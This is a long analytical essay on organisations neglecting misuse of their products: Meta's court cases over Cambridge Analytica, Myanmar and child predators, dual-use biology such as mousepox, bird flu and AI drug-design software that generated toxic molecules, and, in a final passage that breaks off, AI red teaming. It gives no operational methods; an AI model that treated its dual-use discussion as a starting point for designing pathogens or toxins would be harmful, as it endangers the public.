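New Mexico sued Facebook in 2021. On 25 September 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that 26 of 29 public statements by the company and its executives were wilfully deceptive. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* that nine of the 26 concerned the company's response to Cambridge Analytica. Others were about hate speech and misinformation.

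The jury counted a violation for each person in a statement's expected audience. It assigned 2.1 million violations, about the population of New Mexico, to each of 11 statements in major news outlets, and 1,386,648 to each of 15 statements Facebook made through its own channels. The total was 43,899,720. At the legal maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would have been about $219 billion. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew reduced this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation, with 15% annual interest until Meta pays, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026).

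Meta said it would appeal and was confident of winning. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the lawsuit an attempt to impose "a tax on speech". The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026) reports that the company had asked for a limit of $3.45 billion and argued that it doesn't sell user data and that the state never proved anyone was misled. At trial its lawyers called the evidence outdated and said that New Mexico had found only one other data breach in five years of gathering material. That last point is less persuasive because Facebook couldn't see what developers did with the data.

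The weakest part of the judgment is the counting, which assumes that every resident of the state, including babies, was in the audience for all 11 statements in the news. Law professors interviewed for *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) said Meta would probably argue that only people who saw a statement should count. Six other states settled their Cambridge Analytica lawsuits for $459.2 million in total, so a much smaller penalty would not be surprising.

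Even if the judgment is upheld, it does little to make companies look for misuse. The jury punished Facebook for what it had told the public, including its statements about investigating other developers. If it had never promised an investigation, the jury would have had fewer statements to count. The penalty gives companies a reason to be careful about reassuring the public, but they can respond either by investigating more thoroughly or by saying less.

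### Facebook in Myanmar

Few people in Myanmar had internet access until 2014, when new phone networks brought the price of a SIM card down to a dollar or two. By 2018 about 18 million people there used Facebook, and many of them thought of it as the internet. Anyone could post in Burmese to a huge audience. Facebook relied mainly on users to report dangerous posts and on staff to read the reports.

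Reuters described the early warnings in a 2018 investigation. Aela Callan, a journalist studying hate speech in Myanmar, met a senior Facebook executive in November 2013 to discuss posts attacking Muslims. In July 2014 a false accusation of rape spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. In May 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Myanmar, told staff in a talk at Facebook's headquarters that their platform risked playing the role that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide.

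At the time Facebook had almost nobody who could read what people were posting. These figures come from Reuters and, for the last row, from Facebook:

| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 |
| Early 2015 | 2 |
| Mid-2018 | About 60 |
| November 2018 | 99 |

Facebook had 60 reviewers for its 18 million users in Myanmar, or one for every 300,000. Software couldn't make up for the shortage of reviewers. Reuters found that Facebook's translation tool had turned a post calling for the killing of Muslims into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". Many people also typed in a non-standard font that computers often misread.

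In August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya militants, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. In 2018 a United Nations fact-finding mission called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate and said senior generals should be investigated for genocide. The mission described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate, and Facebook's response as "slow and ineffective". Later that year the *New York Times* reported that the army had assigned as many as 700 people to a covert propaganda operation on Facebook, which used pages that appeared to be about pop stars and other entertainment.

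Facebook could have examined the risk that posts would contribute to violence in Myanmar without waiting for proof that they had. Their role was uncertain, since the army had driven out more than 200,000 Rohingya in 1978, long before Facebook existed, and the UN mission itself wanted an independent study of how far posts had led to violence.

Facebook had no examination of its role in Myanmar to show until 2018, when it commissioned one from BSR, a non-profit that advises businesses on human rights. BSR interviewed about 60 people and concluded that Facebook had become a means of inciting violence, although Facebook alone couldn't solve the country's problems. When Facebook published the report that November, it agreed that it hadn't been doing enough. In August, a year after the worst of the violence began, it had removed the army chief's account and dozens of other accounts and pages, which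 together had nearly 12 million followers.

The warnings about Myanmar were unusually good. They specified the country, the target and the method, they reached people at headquarters, and the Mandalay riots had already borne them out. These details matter because Facebook may receive urgent warnings from many countries, most of them not followed by mass murder. Nobody outside Meta can count those other warnings, so it is fair to ask whether any warning found afterwards stood out at the time.

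The record up to 2017 best fits a failure to investigate. Facebook relied on Burmese-speaking reviewers to find out what was happening in Myanmar, as well as to remove posts, but hired only one or two. By September 2017 it was also failing to act on what it was told. That month, messages spread on Facebook Messenger warning Buddhists of a Muslim attack on 11 September, and Muslims of a Buddhist attack the same day. Zuckerberg later said that the company's systems had detected the messages. Six Myanmar organisations replied in an open letter that they had found the messages themselves and emailed Facebook, and that the messages had spread for days.

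### Adults looking for children

Instagram and Facebook suggest accounts for users to follow or befriend. The software bases these suggestions on each user's past activity, so an adult who follows many children will get suggestions for more children's accounts. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, told a New Mexico court that if a user's interest is little girls, the product "will be really good at connecting you with little girls".

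Meta had tested how often it recommended teenagers to groomers, adults who win a child's trust in order to abuse them. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes an internal document from June 2019: "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens." Bloomberg reported that another June 2019 document put the share at 27% for groomers, compared with 7% for adults in general. In October 2020 a Meta employee wrote in a chat that the feature "People You May Know" was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules.

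New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. Its investigators had set up a profile of a 13-year-old girl, which child abusers "simply inundated" with images and solicitations, according to a news report quoted in NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). Jurors also heard about sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish a child's nude pictures. A state investigator testified that police received dozens of reports each month about New Mexico victims on Instagram. The court added that sextortionists use Snapchat more than any other platform.

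On 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The jury counted 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and awarded the maximum of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The state had sought about $2.1 billion. Meta disagreed with the verdict and planned to appeal, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026).

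The jury in the child safety case counted the young people who had used the platforms without proper information about the risks. The September jury, which heard the case over Cambridge Analytica and content rules, multiplied the number of statements by the size of their audiences. This difference largely explains why the child safety penalty was less than a fiftieth of the other. A company that used these penalties to set its safety budget would conclude that misleading adults about their data was much worse than misleading children about predators.

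On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million into a fund for treatment and prevention. Meta must also stop recommending minors' accounts to adults who aren't already connected to them, and disable an adult's accounts after one proven case of child sexual exploitation. It must comply for five years, but that period is paused during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. PBS reports that Meta has said it will appeal, and that the new safeguards would apply only in New Mexico.

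Meta had made its own changes in 2021, restricting adults' messages to teenagers who didn't follow them and making new Instagram accounts private by default for children under 16. In September 2024 it introduced Teen Accounts, which extended such protections to existing users. Biedscheid credited Meta with "significant improvements" during the lawsuit and adopted many of its proposals, but refused the state's requests for an outside monitor and for changes to the design of its algorithms.

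The 2019 test shows that this case was mainly a failure to act. Meta had looked for the misuse, found it and measured how its own product contributed. The company then took about two years to introduce the main protections for new accounts and five to extend them widely.

Biedscheid also gave a newer example, Meta's AI chatbots. Meta had argued at length that teenagers get round its age checks and other safety tools. Yet when the evidence turned to chatbots, he wrote, the company expressed "exasperated surprise" that users didn't follow the instructions. He found it "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that people would use chatbots maliciously or mischievously, and ordered Meta to prevent minors from having romantic or sexual conversations with its chatbots.

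### The research Meta allegedly stopped

School districts suing Meta alleged in a federal court filing, made public in November 2025, that the company worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a study called Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filing, Meta then stopped the work and told staff that media coverage had influenced the participants. One employee compared keeping quiet about such results to the behaviour of tobacco companies.

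Meta answered that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that the lawyers had picked quotations to mislead. The method did have an obvious weakness, since people who give up Facebook for a week know they have done so and may report feeling better because they expect to. One test of Meta's explanation is whether it went on to support a better study. In the same year it worked with outside academics on an experiment with about 35,000 participants, some of whom stayed off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the US election. The results, published in 2025, showed a small improvement in people's emotional state. Meta's involvement counts against the idea that it blocked all such research, though it doesn't explain why the company kept its own earlier result to itself.

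Project Mercury concerned ordinary use of Facebook, so the allegation about it, even if true, isn't evidence about misuse. A closer example comes from Jason Sattizahn, the former researcher whose testimony about Meta's lawyers a federal judge considered in August 2026. In 2025, Sattizahn told the *Washington Post* and a Senate committee about an interview in Germany with a family that used Meta's virtual-reality headsets. A teenage boy said adults had sexually propositioned his little brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said a manager then ordered the deletion of the recording and the notes. Meta denied suppressing research and said that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in the division that makes the headsets, but that figure doesn't show whether the records of this interview were deleted.

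If Sattizahn's account is right, the company got rid of what researchers had begun to learn about a misuse, and could then say it had never investigated it. That would be worse than not following up a suspicion, because someone would have had to recognise that the finding was important to want it gone.

### Why addictive design is a separate complaint

A teenager who scrolls through Instagram until two in the morning is using it as Meta intended. If this harms the teenager, the harm comes from intended use, and to understand it a company needs to study its ordinary customers rather than imagine how a criminal might use the product. On 25 March 2026, the day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that Meta and YouTube had designed addictive products. The Los Angeles verdict does not show whether either company overlooked misuse.

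The New Mexico case combined complaints about predators with complaints about mental health. Most of the $567 million is for mental-health treatment, and the order also requires Meta to hide "like" counts from minors by default and restrict notifications at night and during school hours. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole sum, or the whole $375 million, to Meta's failure to stop predators. The same is true of the $17.1 billion settlement that Meta reached with many states in August 2026, which mainly resolved claims about teenagers' mental health.

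The two harms share a cause in the recommendation software, which Meta set to predict what would hold a user's attention, whether the user was a bored 14-year-old or an adult looking for children. But the remedies can differ. Meta can stop suggesting any children's accounts to an adult without anyone else noticing, while removing endless scrolling changes the product for everyone. Biedscheid made a similar distinction, partly for legal reasons, when he restricted recommendations of minors but left endless scrolling and autoplay video alone.

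### Growth and the safety staff

In June 2016 Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice president, wrote an internal memo arguing that connecting people was good in itself, even if someone died in a terrorist attack planned with the company's tools. After BuzzFeed published it in 2018, Bosworth said he had written it to provoke discussion and hadn't agreed with it even at the time, and Mark Zuckerberg said he strongly disagreed with it. The memo is poor evidence of company policy but better evidence that senior people had considered the possibility of deadly misuse well before the worst violence in Myanmar.

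The school districts allege that in 2019 Meta's researchers recommended making all teenagers' accounts private by default, and that staff estimated this would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day. According to the filing, the growth team calculated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. Meta disputes the filing's picture of its motives. But if the figures are right, the company had estimated both the benefit of the change and the loss of users, which is more than most companies do, and it still waited. This is the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, except that the neglected task was measurable too. Lost users presumably counted for more in the company's targets than unwanted interactions.

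Short experiments make this worse. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified for New Mexico, said that Meta commonly judged changes by very short-term tests. Such a test can show within days that fewer suggestions lead to fewer new connections. But a groomer may spend months winning a child's trust, so the harm from an extra suggestion will usually appear after the experiment ends, if it ever appears in the company's data.

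Meta has spent heavily on safety in absolute terms. Zuckerberg promised in 2018 to have more than 20,000 people working on security and content review by the end of that year, and in 2021 the company put the number at 40,000. It cut about 21,000 jobs across the business in 2022 and 2023, including more than 100 positions related to trust, integrity and responsibility that CNBC found in US labour filings. That is a small share of 40,000, but the number is a poor guide to whether Meta lost the people who knew where problems were likely to arise.

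Where staff worked mattered at least as much as how many there were. According to documents leaked in 2021 by former employee Frances Haugen, 87% of the time Facebook spent identifying misinformation went to the United States, which had about a tenth of its daily users. The company said the figure excluded its outside fact-checkers. Even so, the gap is large and hard to explain except by where advertisers, journalists and regulators were paying attention.

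New Mexico's police said that about three-quarters of the reports of suspected child abuse they received from Meta required a warrant before an officer could open them, because no employee had looked at the material first. The commander of the state's unit for such crimes testified that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". This was another way for Meta to save on staff, and in effect it moved the cost of reviewing its platforms to the police, who had less money for it.

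### How much does scale excuse?

More than three billion people use Meta's apps every day. If one in a million of them does something terrible, that is 3,000 people a day. No company could stop them all, because software will miss some and reviewers will misjudge others. A count of horrible cases therefore can't show that a platform neglected misuse, though Meta's critics sometimes argue as if it could.

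Identifying groomers is difficult even with good software. Suppose one adult in 10,000 on a platform is looking for children to abuse, and a program catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among a million adults, it will flag 99 abusers and 9,999 innocent people. Banning everyone it flags would be grossly unfair, but the company could stop suggesting children's accounts to them, which would barely affect the innocent adults. A company that can't identify the guilty can often still choose a precaution that is harmless to everyone else. The August order goes further and protects minors from being suggested to any adult they aren't connected with, so Meta doesn't have to identify groomers at all.

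Meta has to know which users are children, and the scale defence is strongest here because thirteen-year-olds rarely have identity documents or a credit history. Biedscheid accepted that a federal privacy law limits the data Meta can collect from younger children, even to train software that would detect them. He called the measures he ordered "far from ideal or sufficient" and said that legislators would have to do the rest.

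Scale also makes it cheaper to look for misuse, relative to the harm at stake. In the earlier model, a maker that bore 5% of the harm would lose money on a $0.4 million study. Suppose the product has a hundred times as many users, so that both the possible harm and the cost of the fix are a hundred times larger, while the study costs the same. The study is then worth $1 million to the maker before its cost, and pays for itself. Small companies can plead that they couldn't afford to investigate, but Meta can't. (The EU now requires the largest platforms to assess such risks.)

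The excuse is weakest for friends' data, because Facebook decided what every app could request and could have withdrawn access to that data from all of them at once. It is somewhat stronger for child safety, since no design would keep every predator away, although Meta chose what its software recommended. In Myanmar, Facebook couldn't have read every post, but it could have hired more than two people who could read Burmese. Biedscheid argued that Meta has a duty to prevent the harms its activities create and, where it can't prevent them, to minimise the burden on everyone else.

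## Biology: research that can be turned to harm

University biologists don't have to please advertisers or meet monthly targets for new users, but they too can leave misuse unexamined. Dual-use research is done for good ends, but people could also use its results to cause serious harm. For example, a study of why a vaccine fails may help readers improve the vaccine or defeat it. The product is often knowledge, which nobody can take back once a journal has published it.

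Scientists usually know best what is new in their own work and how hard it would be to repeat, but they often aren't the first to ask who else might want to repeat it.

### Mousepox

In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed more people in the 20th century than all the wars of that century, as Lewis, Millett and colleagues point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018). Some scientists feared that the result would help somebody get round the smallpox vaccine.

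Two committees had reviewed the experiment in advance, one at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and one that advised the government on genetic modification. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the researchers had mentioned that the virus might kill the mice, but called this unlikely because earlier test mice had been resistant. Ron Jackson, one of the researchers, said that neither committee raised anything beyond routine containment. The CSIRO committee had considered risks to people and the environment, a category that includes the virus escaping from the laboratory but not a stranger using the published paper to attempt something more harmful.

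The possibility of misuse came up only when the researchers had a result to publish. They consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, who saw no reason to suppress it. The government didn't object either, because the work hadn't broken the treaty against biological weapons. That test was easy to pass, since the treaty allows research with a peaceful or defensive purpose.

Another group at the same institution thought that nobody should have attempted the experiment because the result was predictable. Hindsight may have influenced this view, but earlier research supports it. Jackson pointed out that four previous papers had described a related virus becoming more lethal after a similar change. He said this to explain why nobody had expected trouble over publication, but it also suggests that a competent reviewer could have foreseen at least part of the result.

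### Bird flu

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made a bird flu virus contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in the United States and Japan, had reached the same general conclusion by a different experiment. The natural virus rarely spread from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. (The true rate may be lower, since mild cases often go untested.)

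The US government had funded the work. In December 2011 the government's advisers on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers paused similar experiments, and the Dutch government tried to apply export controls. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers came out in full that year.

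By then every option was bad, because the experiments were finished and Fouchier had described one of them to an audience. Lewis and colleagues argue that a late attempt at secrecy can make things worse, because the row draws attention to the information and bad actors can learn from it which approaches experts fear. Supporters of the research said health agencies needed to know which changes to watch for in wild viruses, while opponents said the scientists were creating the danger they claimed to be studying. The two sides could have had this argument before the experiments began.

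In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council listed making a pathogen more transmissible among the experiments that needed review beforehand. But Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, write that dual use was largely ignored until the bird flu dispute. The committee had identified the risk, so a failure of imagination can't explain the delay.

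### Drug designers who had never thought of it

The clearest case of an organisation failing to imagine misuse is Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to design drugs. A Swiss government laboratory invited it to speak at a conference about how people could misuse such software. "The thought had never struck us," Urbina and colleagues wrote in 2022, and they called themselves naive. They worked mostly on computers and associated security with people who handle pathogens and toxic chemicals. Even their own projects on Ebola and neurotoxins hadn't made them think of misuse.

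To prepare the talk, the team tested whether their software could design poisons. In under six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that met the threshold they had set, including known chemical weapons. The team didn't make any of the molecules or check whether anyone could, so the test doesn't show that the software would give someone a working weapon. But it does show that the first check took little effort, though scientists with decades of experience ran it only after somebody asked.

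The researchers' expertise may even have kept them from seeing the problem. They had spent years predicting toxicity in order to avoid it, so they saw a poisonous molecule as a failed drug. Their account is also more believable than most, because they remembered no foresight, although hindsight bias would tend to make them remember some.

*Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, a report on the conference, notes that an invitation often encourages speakers to consider the misuse of their own work. This invitation led to more than most do. The team published its findings and briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The team also asked how many of the hundreds of similar companies, too many for a conference held every two years to invite, had ever considered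 how their work could be misused.

### What the surveys found

The US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) published the first large survey on the subject in 2009. They had emailed 10,000 AAAS members who were life scientists. The National Academies' methods chapter, *Approach*, reports that 1,570 people (about 16%) completed the questionnaire and another 384 answered part of it.

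The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* reported that 16% of respondents currently doing research thought their work had dual-use potential. Of the 82 respondents who said their work fell into one of seven categories that government advisers had selected for possible review, 30% didn't consider it dual use. Some of them may have been right, since the categories were only meant to pick out work for a first look.

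In the survey, 15% of respondents said they had changed their research because they feared that someone might misuse it for bioterrorism. At a biosecurity meeting in Budapest, 43 of 59 people had guessed that fewer than ten American scientists had ever done so, but 260 respondents said they had. The most common change was to talk less about the work (9%), and the least common was not to submit a paper (1%). Journal editors therefore see little of this caution. When the American Society for Microbiology screened more than 16,000 manuscripts, only four were changed and two more went unpublished.

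Scientists who care about misuse were probably more likely to answer the survey, so 15% may be too high for the whole profession. The National Academies committee treated the survey as a source of hypotheses rather than conclusions.

Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, surveyed a much smaller group but got a higher response rate. They invited 347 people at one prestigious American university in early 2022, and 183 replied (53%). After removing people who had rushed or failed attention checks, they analysed 127 responses. Each person answered questions about only one type of risk, or about a separate set of topics, so most results are based on fewer than 40 people.

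Greene and colleagues asked researchers how often a typical scientist in their field should consider a risk, and how often they considered it themselves. For deliberate misuse, only one of seven faculty members and one of 24 other researchers met their own standard. The most common answer among the other researchers was that they never or almost never considered it. Lack of training may be part of the reason, since only 13% had received training on deliberate misuse and 7% on the release of dangerous information, compared with 70% on laboratory accidents. Most also said their laboratories never or almost never discussed misuse at meetings.

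Of the scientists asked about deliberate misuse, 82% agreed that considering it was at least informally their responsibility. But many seem to think it concerns kinds of research other than their own, and most respondents said that their own laboratory could do little or no harm. That may well be true, as almost all of them worked at the lower levels of biological containment, but people who have never considered a danger are poor judges of how large it is. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports a similar pattern from interviews in Switzerland. People who worked with harmful infectious agents discussed misuse regularly, while those in other fields rated awareness as low, even among biosafety officers. Graduate students said their courses had covered safety and scientific integrity but not misuse.

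Careers also depend on publishing. Only seven of the respondents in the American university survey thought that career pressure encouraged scientists to consider any of the risks. Lewis and colleagues observe that universities seldom give tenure for papers that scientists hold back. Scientists also have more to lose the longer a project runs. Respondents rated the burden of dealing with dangerous information at 2.39 out of 5 when designing a study and 3.29 when writing it up, the stage the bird flu researchers had reached.

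Journals weren't well prepared to ask whether the research they published could be misused. In a survey described in *One Study, Two Paths*, David Resnik and colleagues contacted 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual-use".

### From a list of agents to a judgement of risk

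The 2004 committee, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, described seven kinds of experiment that deserved discussion before anyone carried them out or published them in full. It wanted scientists to govern themselves, with advice from the government. The government took a larger role after the bird flu dispute.

| Date | Step | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Fink report | Proposed review of seven kinds of experiment |
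| 2012 | First government-wide policy | Covered federally funded work with a listed agent that also fell into one of seven categories |
| 2014 | Policy for institutions, and a funding pause | Made institutions review such work, and paused some flu, SARS and MERS experiments |
| 2017 | Framework for possible pandemic pathogens | Added review before funding |
| 2024 | Combined policy | Merged the earlier rules and widened the list |
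| May 2025 | Executive order | Suspended some research and ordered a new policy |
| July 2026 | New policy | Covers any biological agent, according to the possible consequences |

A list is easy to apply, because a scientist can see at once whether an agent is on it. But someone has to recognise a danger before adding it. The 2012 list had 15 agents, and mousepox wasn't one of them, so the policy would not have covered the 2001 experiment. It also didn't cover drug-design software, which involves no agent, or organisms that nobody has made yet. People whose work isn't on a list may also feel that they have been cleared, much as people trusted the pruned fault trees.

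In May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump issued an order on "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, for instance by helping it to spread. The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. They missed the deadline, as Reason (2025) reported that September, and published the new policy almost eleven months late.

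The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes a shift from list-based to risk-based oversight. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, if serious harm to society could follow. Before applying for funding, scientists must state in writing whether their project might fall under the ban. A single independent body reviews the doubtful cases and may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years, so scientists can no longer safely rely on not having looked for them.

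The new policy would have covered mousepox in principle, but it might still have missed the experiment. It excludes outcomes that experts would consider possible but "highly unlikely", and the mousepox researchers had told their reviewers that a lethal virus was unlikely. Once the lethal virus appeared, the policy would have required them to stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Until a dangerous result appears, the policy depends on the foresight of scientists, few of whom have had any training in how research can be misused.

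In its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House promised to discourage "subjective interpretation", but the policy that followed seems to require more of it. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said it could turn out either too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist who worked with Lewis on the 2018 paper, thought it was meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. The article reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If that is typical, officials have been stopping research that was never very dangerous, and scientists may learn to avoid the subject instead of examining it.

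The 2025 suspension stays in force until funding agencies issue guidance and set up the new reviews. The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue the guidance and universities until January 2027 to form their own review committees. NIH (2026), the main American funder of medical research, has drafted separate safety rules that would cover all biohazards.

Private research remains the largest gap. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy, and covering them would take a new law. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in the rules for checking orders of synthetic DNA.

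Greene and colleagues suggest catching unfamiliar work with less effort by giving every project a short check and fully reviewing only the few that raise a concern. The Dutch biosecurity office already publishes a checklist for this kind of short check. The drug designers could have completed it in minutes, though it can only prompt people to consider the questions it lists.

### Why mirror life was different

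In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* and a 299-page technical report about mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Nobody has made one, and the group thought it would take at least a decade. They concluded that people, animals and plants might have little defence against mirror bacteria, and advised against creating them unless strong new evidence showed that they would be safe. One member, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped after studying the risks.

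In this case, the experts considered the risks early and recommended stopping work in their own field. They warned about accidents as well as misuse, but their example shows that expertise doesn't have to prevent people from seeing danger.

Several things probably made this easier. The group combined people who knew how one might build such a cell with specialists in immunity, ecology and security who could say what it might do. No company was selling mirror bacteria and few careers depended on them, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished papers to defend. The group also allowed for research on mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs, so work on the most promising applications could continue.

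Unlike the maker of a luggage tracker, the scientists would have been harmed too, because a microbe that threatened most living things would threaten them and their families. This suggests that mirror life is a poor guide to ordinary dual-use research, where the likely victims are strangers.

The case is also hard to verify, because nobody can safely test the prediction. Huxiu reports that scientists disagree about a ban. The US government has sided with the group, and under its 2026 policy it won't fund the creation of mirror organisms.

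### AI models for biology

Some biologists now train AI models on biological data, such as the sequences and structures of proteins, instead of ordinary text. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* explains that a model that helps researchers design a treatment may also help someone make a virus more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% (about 11 tools) had any form of safeguard.

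Many of the others may not need one, so the 3% figure doesn't mean that 97% of the tools are dangerous. A second study in the same report covered only the highest-performing tools. It rated 23% of them as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the best tools therefore had high potential for misuse and was free for anyone to copy. Their makers can't withdraw the copies people already have.

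This is a good reason to examine a model before release, as *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* recommends, giving priority to abilities that could contribute to a pandemic. But the 2026 policy doesn't ban purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. The rules apply once someone proposes to make what the computer has designed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government will monitor the technology instead. A test like the one the drug designers ran would still be voluntary.

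Some virologists doubt that the danger is so great. In interviews reported in *Virologist Opinions*, they questioned whether AI would be better than nature at making pathogens worse, and why anyone planning an attack would bother with it when simpler means exist. These are reasonable doubts about today's attackers, but the same virologists expected the tools to improve. (Developers test general-purpose chatbots for biological risks separately.)

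### When a warning spreads the idea

Studying misuse can be dangerous if it gives somebody an idea. Lewis and colleagues call this an information hazard, a risk from spreading true information. They report that American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. The mousepox paper attracted heavy press coverage, which revived after the anthrax letters of October 2001. The Federation of American Scientists says that the media widely portrayed the experiments as significant for weapons development, so people who would never have opened the *Journal of Virology* could learn from a newspaper that the result mattered.

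The drug designers faced the same problem. They showed reviewers the details of their method but left them out of the published paper. Anyone could still read that the test had worked. They wrote that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to make the software produce them again.

The risk of publishing an easily discovered idea depends on who might misuse it. Lewis and colleagues argue that a few highly skilled attackers would probably discover such an idea themselves, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. Publishing is riskier if there are many unskilled attackers, because even an obvious idea may be one they couldn't have come up with alone. Nobody has a reliable count of either group, which is partly why scientists still disagree about the bird flu papers.

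Secrecy can also do harm. In 2013 researchers reported a new toxin that existing treatments apparently couldn't neutralise, and they withheld data that might have helped someone make it. Without that data, it was harder for other laboratories to work on a treatment. When some of those laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted the finding about existing treatments, a mistake that could have been corrected sooner without the secrecy.

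The hazard is therefore a better argument against careless publication than against studying misuse. Scientists can discuss a misuse with a few trusted reviewers before an experiment, when there is no result to leak and the plan is still easy to change. The reviewers need to come from outside the project, since *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* points to the conflict of interest when researchers judge their own work. They should also keep a record, even a confidential one, or an organisation could use the fear of spreading ideas as an excuse for never writing any down. If other laboratories need a warning, it can often leave out the method. For example, a drug company can learn that it should test its software without seeing a list of the molecules that another company found.

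## Red teaming and the misuse of AI systems

The drug designers tested their software only because a conference had asked them to talk about misuse. Most large developers of chatbots and image generators now run such tests before a major release. They call this red teaming, which means assigning people to act as adversaries of a plan or product to find its weaknesses. Threat modelling produces a list of ways to abuse a system, and a red team tries them out.

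A red team can settle an argument about whether a misuse is possible. But it seldom finds harms that its instructions leave out, and it usually has no power over what the company does next.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union.

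Armies also wanted people who would criticise their own side's thinking. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit for this after 1973, when its analysts had wrongly agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat. The US Army later opened a school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, that taught officers to challenge a plan's assumptions.

Commanders don't always welcome a red team that succeeds. In 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, a war game that cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red side and sank 16 American warships early on. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what his forces could do, and he stepped down in protest. The organisers replied that thousands of troops still had other things to practise. That was a fair reason to refloat the ships, but it didn't make the American side's later victory proof that its plan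 worked.

Computer security adopted the adversarial part of red teaming. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency had teams attacking its own classified systems, and AI developers later borrowed the practice from computer security. In August 2023, at the hacker conference DEF CON, 2,244 people spent a weekend trying to make eight chatbots misbehave on 21 topics chosen by the organisers. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming has lost its other part, which was to question a plan before anyone carried it out. Most AI red teams instead test something that already exists.

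### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to let people in its messaging app edit any photo by typing what they would like changed.

The red team first agrees on its scope with the company. It will test the finished feature, including the sharing buttons, because a picture does more harm once a whole school has seen it. The scope lists the harms the team will test for, such as sexual images of real people and faked evidence, and explains why each excluded harm was left out.

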